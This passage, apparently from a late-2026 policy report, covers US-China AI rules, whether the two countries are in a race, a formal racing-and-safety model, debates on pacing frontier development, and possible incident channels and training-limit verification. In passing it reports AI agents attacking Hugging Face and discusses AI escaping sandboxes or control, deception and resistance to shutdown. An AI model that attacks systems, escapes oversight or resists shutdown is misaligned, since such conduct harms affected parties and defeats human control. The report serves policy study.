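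Industry groups argue that companies can't easily follow 50 sets of rules, and that small companies would suffer most. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objects to freezing state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The industry argument is stronger for consumer products, where state laws differ and many companies are small. The frontier laws apply to a few very large developers, and California's and New York's are already similar.

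The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December 2026. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They are short of the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill in the Senate and far short of the two-thirds needed in both houses to override a veto. Members of both parties support mandatory rules for frontier models, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make the scope and timing of those rules uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

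### Is China stricter?

| Risk | China: binding | China: voluntary or planned | US: binding | US: voluntary or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political content | Tests and registration before a public launch | TC260's framework | No general rule; conditions on models that federal agencies buy | None |
| Consumer harm | Labels; limits on human-like services | Further TC260 standards | State laws on chatbots and labels; general consumer law | Proposed federal rules |
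| Cyber and biological misuse | Reports of serious security incidents; no test for these dangers before release | TC260's framework; CAICT's tests; proposed export licences | California: published frameworks and incident reports; New York from 2027 | CAISI's tests; White House accord; FRONTIER Act |
| Loss of control | No specific test before release | May 2026 agent policy; mandatory agent standard in draft | California: published frameworks and incident reports; New York from 2027 | White House accord; FRONTIER Act |

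China is stricter in that officials can stop a company from launching a chatbot until the chatbot passes a test. No American regulator has this power over AI models in general. But the test is mainly meant to protect political order and ordinary users. For the most extreme risks, California's disclosure law requires more of developers than any rule yet binding in China, although a developer could obey the California law and still release a dangerous model.

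So the claim that each country is strict about different things fits the law better. OhmyNews argues that Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society. That describes China's binding rules fairly well but not its guidance, since TC260 now writes in detail about deception and resistance to shutdown. Tse thinks experts in the two countries largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

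China could probably extend its rules to new dangers more easily than the United States could. The CAC already has a registration system, and TC260 could add questions about biology or hacking to the required tests without a new law. In the United States, a similar requirement would need an act of Congress or a series of state laws.

However, a list of questions would be a weak test for agents. Finding out whether a model can carry out a long cyberattack or escape from a sandbox takes specialists, realistic test environments and days of work. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory have some of that expertise, but developers would only have to pass their tests if the CAC made them a condition of release. The mandatory agent standard is the CAC's first obvious chance to do so. If the final version only requires companies to keep logs and ask users for permission, California will still have the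 stronger rule on loss of control.

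## Does the evidence support the idea of a race?

The evidence supports the idea of a race only in part. Companies in both countries are trying to build more general AI, and American leaders describe a contest with one winner. But the Chinese government hasn't acted as if it were trying to reach general AI first, and nobody knows whether reaching it first would bring a lasting advantage. The question matters because many Americans oppose slowing AI development on the grounds that China would overtake the United States.

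Competition between two countries is a race only if both want the same thing, the first to reach it gains much more than the second, and each speeds up because of the other. If any of these conditions is missing, a country loses less by slowing down than the word "race" implies.

### Is China trying to build general AI?

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project in 2024 to acquire AGI. The White House called its AI plan "Winning the Race". David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*). Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

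Chinese policy documents put much more emphasis on using AI. In his April testimony, Chan described China as running several different races: to make models more efficient, to get people to use them, and to put AI into machines. Robots and other physical uses of AI are a priority in China's latest five-year plan and a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has used Wu's plan to argue that an American moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion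 in AI over three years, but that covers all its AI work. Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

A government that expected to lose a race to AGI would have good reason to deny that it was in one. Chan himself partly attributes China's focus on applications to its shortage of chips and capital. Beijing's actions are therefore better evidence than its statements. It discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's powerful H200 chips, and it lets them publish their best models, which American developers can then study. Both decisions would be strange for a government that expected the first country to build AGI to win everything within a few years.

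They make more sense as part of a longer plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China spends about ten years catching up in chips, accepts weaker models in the meantime, and tries to gain more from using them in factories, drones and robots. The essay adds that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence. That claim was harder to defend by September 2026, when TC260, the Chinese standards committee, warned that AI was beginning to improve itself. But a government can take that danger seriously without trying to build such AI.

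Rendall and colleagues concluded in October that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". That fits the government's conduct so far, although outsiders could miss a secret programme.

### Would arriving first matter?

The case for a large advantage depends on AI speeding up its own development. Rendall and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, ten times the normal rate. If progress sped up tenfold once a country's models reached a certain level, the leader would make 70 months of progress at the old rate, or nearly six years, before a rival seven months behind reached that level. The gap in ability would be ten times as large even though the rival was still seven months behind.

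A lead like that might have military uses. Some analysts worry that superintelligent AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build a missile defence good enough to make the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such plans. Spies might also steal the technology, and even brilliant designs have to be bought and built before they change anything. American companies have led in AI since 2023 without gaining anything like dominance over China, but this doesn't settle the question, because the claim is about more powerful systems than anyone has built.

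*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumption behind a race to superintelligence is also a reason to avoid one. If superintelligence could defeat a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. Trying to build it could also provoke a war with a rival that feared defeat. Even if a country avoided both dangers, whoever controlled the system might have too much power for the country's democracy to survive.

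The paper therefore describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if the other does the same and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. Reassurance can therefore solve a trust dilemma but not a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument will not persuade people who are confident they can keep control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that "it is possible to build AI safely" and that authoritarian states must not build it first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic adds that the leading countries will shape the rules and norms for AI. That influence would be worth having, but it would be a much smaller advantage than military dominance and wouldn't justify the same risks.

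### Does each side speed up because of the other?

In chips, China clearly responded to American actions. Chan identifies two that sharply accelerated its chip programme: the restrictions on Huawei and on advanced chipmaking machines under the first Trump administration, and the export controls of 2022 and 2023. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had 41%. China had set ambitious chip targets as early as 2014, so the controls sped up an existing policy.

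The evidence of a race is weaker for models. DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 shocked American investors, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. But American developers have closer competitors at home. Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American laboratories, while the best Chinese models tend to trail them by no more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI would have had reason to hurry even if China had no AI industry.

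Chinese developers depend on American progress in a way that rivals in an arms race do not. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another, out of the wind. An American advance makes Chinese developers try harder, as it would in an arms race, but it also makes their work easier, so an American slowdown would probably slow China too.

### A model of racing and safety

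Competition can make developers take risks even when all of them understand the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) showed this with a simple mathematical model.

Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winning team's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

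A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options. It can stay behind, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the second team values that success at 1 − *e*. Or it can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It has no reason to overtake as long as

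*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*)

Subtracting *s* from both sides and rearranging gives

*s* ≤ Δ / *e*

The leader can therefore be only as safe as its lead divided by its rival's enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25. The second team then gets 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 from staying behind. To overtake, it would have to cut its safety to 0.05, which would also give it 0.05.

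| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 75% |

The leader's safety halves if its lead is halved and doubles if the enmity is halved. In the last row, the lead and the enmity are both a quarter larger than in the first, and safety is the same. So a policy that widens a country's lead but makes its rival more hostile may not improve safety.

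The leader could take full precautions and let the second team win. In the first example, the second team would then need a safety level of just under 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall from 75% to about 20%. But the leader values its rival's success at only 0.2, so it values this outcome at 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, compared with 0.25 for winning dangerously. It therefore chooses to win dangerously, even though it knows that disaster is more likely.

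Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about capabilities can make a race more dangerous. One of their examples has two teams with enmity of 0.8 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.8. The chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and averages 67% if both teams know their own and each other's. In the model, published estimates of the Chinese lag would therefore do some harm, because each side can see from them when the other is close. But secrecy makes it harder to build trust, and a country that can't measure its rival's capabilities may assume the worst.

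### Where the model may be wrong

The most doubtful assumption is that there will be a single winner. Developers release new models every few months, and a company that falls behind can still sell its products and try again. If coming second is nearly as good as coming first, enmity in the model is low and developers have little reason to cut corners. A single winner would be more likely if self-improving AI turned a short lead into a permanent one.

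The model also treats each competitor as one team. If the teams are companies, the one just behind the leader is usually American, so the leader's margin is a few months at most. If all the American companies coordinated, their nearest rival would be Chinese and the margin would be six to 12 months. This longer margin is a good argument for an agreement within the United States, even if China does not join.

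Precautions may slow AI development less than the model assumes. Astral Codex Ten argues that the effect of safety rules on the race is "too small to matter" compared with the American advantage in chips. That is plausible for rules on testing and disclosure, but less so for a deliberate slowdown. Some precautions, such as better security around a model's weights, could even protect a lead.

Finally, a team's enmity depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a government values winning at 1, a rival's victory at 0 and losing control of AI at −9. On the model's scale, where disaster is 0 and winning is 1, the rival's victory is worth 0.9. Enmity is the gap between that and winning, so it is only 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 would be enough for complete safety. Two governments that strongly dislike each other could still take precautions if both feared losing control much more than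 losing the race.

### How far can the United States slow down?

American AI researchers took up this question in the summer of 2026, in a debate about "pacing", or deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. In July, more than 1,300 employees across all American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

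In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan interpret the letter as a request for the option to slow down. They think the government should prepare that option now, through measures that would do little harm if the risks prove exaggerated.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His plan starts with independent evaluators inside each company. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

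But Amodei wrote that the second step would be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If US companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

If China continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would last 14 months with American developers working at half speed, or 28 months at three-quarters speed. Either way, slowing down would give them seven extra months in total. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risks, but he says the lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. By his figures, democracies probably can't gain that much time unless they widen their lead or China slows down too.

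In November he proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. If this delayed every generation of models by a full 90 days, it would use up a lead of six to 12 months in two to four generations. In practice the lead would shrink more slowly, because developers could do other work while they waited.

The United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down if Chinese developers depend on American progress. If American developers worked at half speed for a year, they would make six months less progress, and a seven-month lead would shrink to one month if China continued at full speed. But if half of China's progress came from following American models, and that half also dropped to half speed, China would make nine months of progress and the lead would shrink to four months. The share of one half is a guess, but the example shows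 why ChinaTalk thinks the United States could slow down on its own without losing its lead.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would require companies to wait longer before releasing finished models. If American companies waited an extra six months, Chinese developers would also get new models to learn from six months later, so the gap might hardly change. The rule would give companies more time for testing, but it wouldn't stop them from using more powerful models internally, where an AI could also escape their control.

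Both arguments are weaker if Chinese developers lose access to American outputs anyway. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data Chinese developers collect by 90–99%. If so, the American lead should grow, but slowing American progress would do less to slow China.

### Is any lead large enough?

In December Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI policy research centre GovAI, objected that nobody says how large the lead has to be. People she met in Washington wanted tighter export controls so that the United States could feel comfortable slowing down, but when she asked how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer. The policies they supported implied that a larger lead is always better, which would mean there is never a point at which to slow down.

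Qian thinks Americans keep finding new reasons to believe China is catching up. People point to its engineers, electricity and data, or to how widely it uses AI, even when its models remain months behind. Some of these advantages are smaller than they seem. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025, though this figure doesn't cover researchers who never left China. Only about 1.1% of the text on the web is in Chinese, so developers in both countries train largely on the same material.

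She is right that a policy of slowing down later needs to state when the slowdown would begin. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader can be completely safe once its lead is as large as its rival's enmity. But if each new restriction makes the other country more hostile, the required lead grows along with the actual lead.

Qian's claim that China is "nowhere close" to catching up in general capability is less convincing. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models three to ten months behind, and if AI speeds up its own development, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal. Officials also have good reason to want a margin for error when the estimates differ this much.

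### How the argument looks from China

Chinese officials and commentators mostly treated Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold China back. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The day before, a senior Chinese security official had accused "certain nations" of using their AI advantages to hinder innovation elsewhere.

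In *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the state-run newspaper Global Times that Amodei wants to restrict Chinese companies because their cheap open models threaten Anthropic's business. Anthropic would certainly benefit from weaker competition. But Amodei also wants rules that would slow his own company, and a commercial motive doesn't make his warnings false.

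Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, made a better objection. Amodei says that pacing AI worldwide requires China's cooperation, but he also wants to slow China down and widen the American lead over the next three to five years. The two aims are compatible, since rivals can negotiate while they compete, but Chinese leaders would have to accept limits that kept China behind, proposed by people who openly say that is the goal.

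Amodei has American critics on both sides. Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he thinks Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to superintelligence itself, even though it hopes to set an example on safety. He adds that a company could set that example from second place.

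Rendall and colleagues take the scholarly criticism of racing further by arguing that a race could lead to war, partly because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so both countries might believe they were ahead. They also cite work by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others on technology companies as "power brokers" in the supposed race. The companies' influence is a reason to be cautious about their claims, since one developer can use the threat from China to argue against regulation, while another can use it to argue for restrictions on Chinese competitors.

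### Do the events of 2026 fit?

Convergence in capabilities should make a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a smaller lead means less safety. Roussel and colleagues reach a similar result in a model where two countries each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the countries are nearly level, both tend to race unless they think losing control of AI would be extremely harmful.

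Divergence would give the leader more room for caution, but might tempt the follower to take risks. Roussel and colleagues use the term "subversion" for cases where the leader pauses and the follower sees a chance to overtake it. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that Amodei's plan assumes this situation and tries to prevent it with chip controls, whereas Roussel and colleagues' model suggests making the follower more afraid of a catastrophe. That is a little unfair, because computing power also helps determine the gap between leader and follower in the model. The article's claim that talk of a single winner makes agreement harder is better supported, since a larger prize for winning leaves less room for a pause in the model.

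Some events fit these predictions. Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional on having a significant lead. Trump cited China when he rejected a slowdown, and in November his administration restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in other countries.

But American developers paused some of their work in August and September, after public rankings had shown the gap narrowing for months. Among Chinese developers, Z.ai delayed a release and Moonshot deliberately weakened its model's hacking skills. If the lead were all that mattered, we would expect the American developers to have become less careful and the Chinese developers to have taken more risks to catch up.

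The summer's incidents explain this caution better than the size of the gap does. They made the danger of losing control look more real, which in both models is a reason to take more care even when the lead is small. But the caution is weak evidence that companies would accept a long slowdown, because the pauses lasted only weeks, far less than the American lead, and the Chinese changes concerned only cybersecurity.

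The situation in 2026 is best described as a commercial race among companies, fiercest within the United States, alongside a contest between the two governments over chips. It could still become a race between the governments to build general AI, especially if each comes to believe that the other has already started. The clearest signs of this in China would be the government ordering companies to pool their chips, a rush to buy the best American chips, and an end to the publication of leading models. By early December 2026, Beijing had drafted licences for exporting its largest models but was still promising automatic approval for open-source releases.

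## What have the two governments agreed, and what could they agree next?

China and the United States have agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. In 2024, they also agreed that humans should control decisions about using nuclear weapons. But they have published almost nothing about how the channel would work, and it is unclear whether the talks planned for late November 2026 took place. The most realistic next steps are a shared definition of an incident and common methods for testing models. Limits on training would be much harder, because neither country could yet check that the other was obeying them.

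### The first talks

President Biden and President Xi agreed to official talks on AI risks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. By American accounts, the US side wanted to discuss the technology's dangers, while the Chinese side turned to export controls. China also said in its summary of the meeting that its delegation had objected to American restrictions. No second round followed.

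The Americans treated chips and safety as separate subjects. China found this harder to accept because the United States was asking it to discuss shared risks while trying to slow its AI industry. TC260's safety framework still lists foreign export controls among the risks of AI.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi met again, in Peru, and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a fairly easy promise to make, because neither country had announced plans to hand that decision to AI, and neither had to reveal anything about its forces. The agreement includes no way to verify compliance, but both governments put the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting.

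### How the talks restarted

Alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, helped revive the talks in May 2026, when President Trump visited Beijing. Afterwards China confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both were worried that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising, while DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments, called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

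The first session came in September, during trade talks in the United States. Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led it, China's commerce ministry told reporters, including National Business Daily. Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts:

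| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Warning system | A communication channel for "SI incidents" | A communication channel for "AI incidents" |

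The texts are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the State Council still wrote "AI". The difference could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that nobody has built, and a channel for incidents involving those would not cover any existing system.

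Neither text requires either government to use the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the summit, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The AI talks benefit from running alongside the trade talks because He and Bessent meet regularly and have direct access to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs or chips could now interrupt talks about safety.

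### What happened in November?

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide".

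Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The second version would allow AI to make many smaller decisions alone. China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. It mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's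 Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader than the one from Peru but commits the two governments to less. It leaves open whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders could come to rely on a machine's recommendations under the pressure of war. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of targets takes part in the decision but may have little control over it.

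Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). But *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he also said he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and had agreed on some "joint guardrails". These statements are compatible if Trump is willing to make arrangements with Beijing but not to accept rules from an international body.

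United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two sides had confirmed the next session of the AI dialogue, a separate event, for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place, and there is no confirmed result.

Relations were getting worse by then. The new American rule on renting chips abroad took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry complained about that rule and about US Treasury sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’* (2026). The Treasury leads the American side of the safety talks and is also sanctioning some of the companies those talks concern. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

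### How would an incident channel work?

Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes the main problem the channel could solve. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into important Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have no clear way to assure Beijing that this wasn't an attack.

For a warning to help, the company first has to notice what its agents have done and tell its own government, which can take too long. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, but the company didn't identify them as the likely attackers until 20 July, according to its technical report. California's law then gives a developer up to 15 days to report most incidents, and the report goes to the state, not the federal government. Chinese companies already have to report serious incidents to the authorities,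 so the Chinese government might learn of a Chinese incident sooner.

The two governments also need a threshold for sending a warning. Stephen Wu, an investor who spoke to AFP, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. If the threshold is too low, officials will send so many notices that the other side stops reading them carefully. If it is too high, nobody will use the channel until a crisis, and neither side will be familiar with it. The governments could require a warning in a few clear cases, such as when a company's agents have entered a system in the other country without permission, and leave the rest to judgement.

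Open-weight models make the threshold harder to write. Bessent wants each side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving "its models", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI can search its records for what its agents did. But if a criminal in a third country downloads a DeepSeek model and uses it to attack an American hospital, neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government will know. A rule based on who built the model would therefore produce more American reports than Chinese ones, even if Chinese models were involved in as many attacks.

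Neither government has said who would staff the channel. A Treasury secretary and a vice-premier can't interpret network records themselves, so each side would need named engineers who are always on call and authorized to talk to the other side. The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem in the 1980s by setting up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices in agreed formats at any hour. The United States could staff the AI channel from CAISI or its cybersecurity agency, and China from the CAC or its national cybersecurity response team.

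Even a well-designed hotline only works if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary. China had also suspended meetings on military safety at sea in 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. Those meetings have since resumed, and the two navies met in Shanghai in November 2026 to review their rules for encounters at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). AI officials could copy that routine by reviewing past incidents every few months and sending test messages in between.

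### Why would anyone believe a warning?

A government behind a deliberate attack could use the same channel to claim that the attack was an accident. Bayes' theorem shows when a notice should change the other side's mind:

odds of an accident after the notice = odds before × P(notice if accident) / P(notice if attack)

Suppose the victim of an intrusion thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. If a government would send a notice in 90% of cases either way, receiving one shouldn't change the victim's estimate. But if the notice includes details that help the victim stop the intrusion, and a government would send such a notice in 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the victim should be 90% confident that it was an accident.

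A useful warning would therefore cover when the activity started, which systems the agents reached, how to recognise their traffic and whether the company has stopped them. It would be even more convincing if it were sent before the victim noticed anything.

The sender can leave out how the model works and how it escaped. It should also be careful about describing unfixed security flaws, because that would help the other country's hackers. But a warning always reveals something to the other government, such as roughly what an unreleased model can do.

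Officials may also hesitate to report an incident because the report is an admission that could lead to lawsuits, sanctions or an angry legislature. Bessent has made reporting harder by telling CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from these, the Chinese models". That isn't true, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. A Chinese official who heard him would reasonably expect Washington to treat a report as proof of guilt. The two governments could agree not to use incident notices to assign blame, a principle that air accident investigators already follow under international rules. They would find this promise easier to keep after a small incident than after a large one.

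### What could they agree next?

The easiest steps are those that reveal little. It also helps if each country can see whether the other is keeping its word.

| Possible step | What each country would reveal | Can the other country check? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of an incident | Almost nothing | Partly, when an incident becomes public |
| Shared test methods | How its testers look for dangers | Yes, if both test the same open-weight model |
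| Duties for developers before release | Its rules and some test results | Partly, from published reports |
| Protection of model weights | Its security standards | Poorly, since close inspection would expose the defences |
| Counting chips and checking their use | Where its data centres are and what they do | Partly, but not for hidden chips |
| Limits on training | Much of what its leading developers are doing | Not reliably yet |

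A long-running unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University has already produced a joint glossary of AI terms. The two governments would still have to turn such terms into rules that an engineer could apply in a few minutes.

Test methods are a natural next subject because both governments want to discuss them. CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could test the same open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, and compare results. Neither would learn anything secret about the model, since anyone can download it. They would find out whether any differences came from the prompts, the number of attempts or the scoring. Exchanging the test questions would be riskier, because a list of dangerous tasks could also help someone train a model to do them.

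The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing in the Chinese magazine Caixin, thinks the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. The two countries wouldn't need identical laws. They could agree, for instance, that every developer should test for a short list of dangers and publish a summary. China would have to require more disclosure from its companies, and the United States would have to make voluntary federal testing mandatory.

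Both governments want to keep the weights of the most dangerous models away from criminals, but each also worries about theft by the other's spies. They could endorse a public security standard, such as the five-level scale RAND has published, without describing their own defences. However, American companies would benefit more, because most leading Chinese developers publish their weights anyway.

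Research on cooperation between rivals supports starting with the simpler steps. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding studied how the United States shared nuclear safety technology with other countries. He found that simple ideas were easier to pass on, while complex systems required engineers to work closely together, which could expose secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It concludes that shared protocols and research on verification look most suitable.

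Joint research on verification is much less sensitive than verification itself. Engineers from both countries could build and attack an inspection system using ordinary chips and an old open-weight model, without either government agreeing to any inspections.

### Why training limits are hard to verify

Most proposals for verifying a limit on training start with chips, because a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them and they are hard to make. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record the weights they are working on. The data centre's owner would record how it trained each model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check that the owner's record was true.

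The sample could be surprisingly small. Training a model like Grok 4 in 130 days takes about 110,000 H100s, which is about 4% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China's computing power. If inspectors checked *n* chips at random, the probability of finding at least one from that training run would be

1 − (1 − 0.04)ⁿ

With 75 chips, this comes to about 95%.

But the calculation assumes that inspectors have a list of every chip. The smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate would be enough for six training runs of that size at once. The companies holding those chips would have to admit to breaking American law to put them on the list, so inspectors would need to find them some other way, for example by looking for buildings that use a lot of electricity.

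Both governments would also have to trust the recording system. In 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chips, so they are unlikely to welcome an American chip that records its own activity. Americans would be just as suspicious of a Huawei chip that did the same. Another difficulty is that whoever repeats parts of the training needs the developer's data and methods. In principle, a sealed computer that both sides had inspected could do the work and report only whether the records matched. Nobody has shown that such a system would withstand a determined attempt by a major government to cheat it.

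Limits based on training compute are also becoming easier to evade. Z.ai greatly improved GLM-5.3's hacking skills without training a new base model, so a developer can make a model more dangerous with a relatively small amount of extra training. Inspectors who looked only for very large training runs would miss that extra training.

The governments would then have to choose a number for the cap. One number, 10^26 operations, already appears for other purposes in California's law, the proposed FRONTIER Act and China's draft export controls. A cap at that level would allow Chinese developers about five times the computation of their largest known training run, but would limit xAI to about a fifth of what it used for Grok 4 in 2025.

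### Unofficial talks and world bodies

Scientists have gone further than governments because they don't have to commit anyone to anything. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. By September 2026, TC260 was warning about similar dangers, though that doesn't prove the scientists influenced it.

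Unofficial groups can also prepare for official talks by testing ideas before a minister has to defend them. In October, experts at Brookings discussed practical ways to run the new dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). These groups can't make companies report to the incident line or decide who will answer it.

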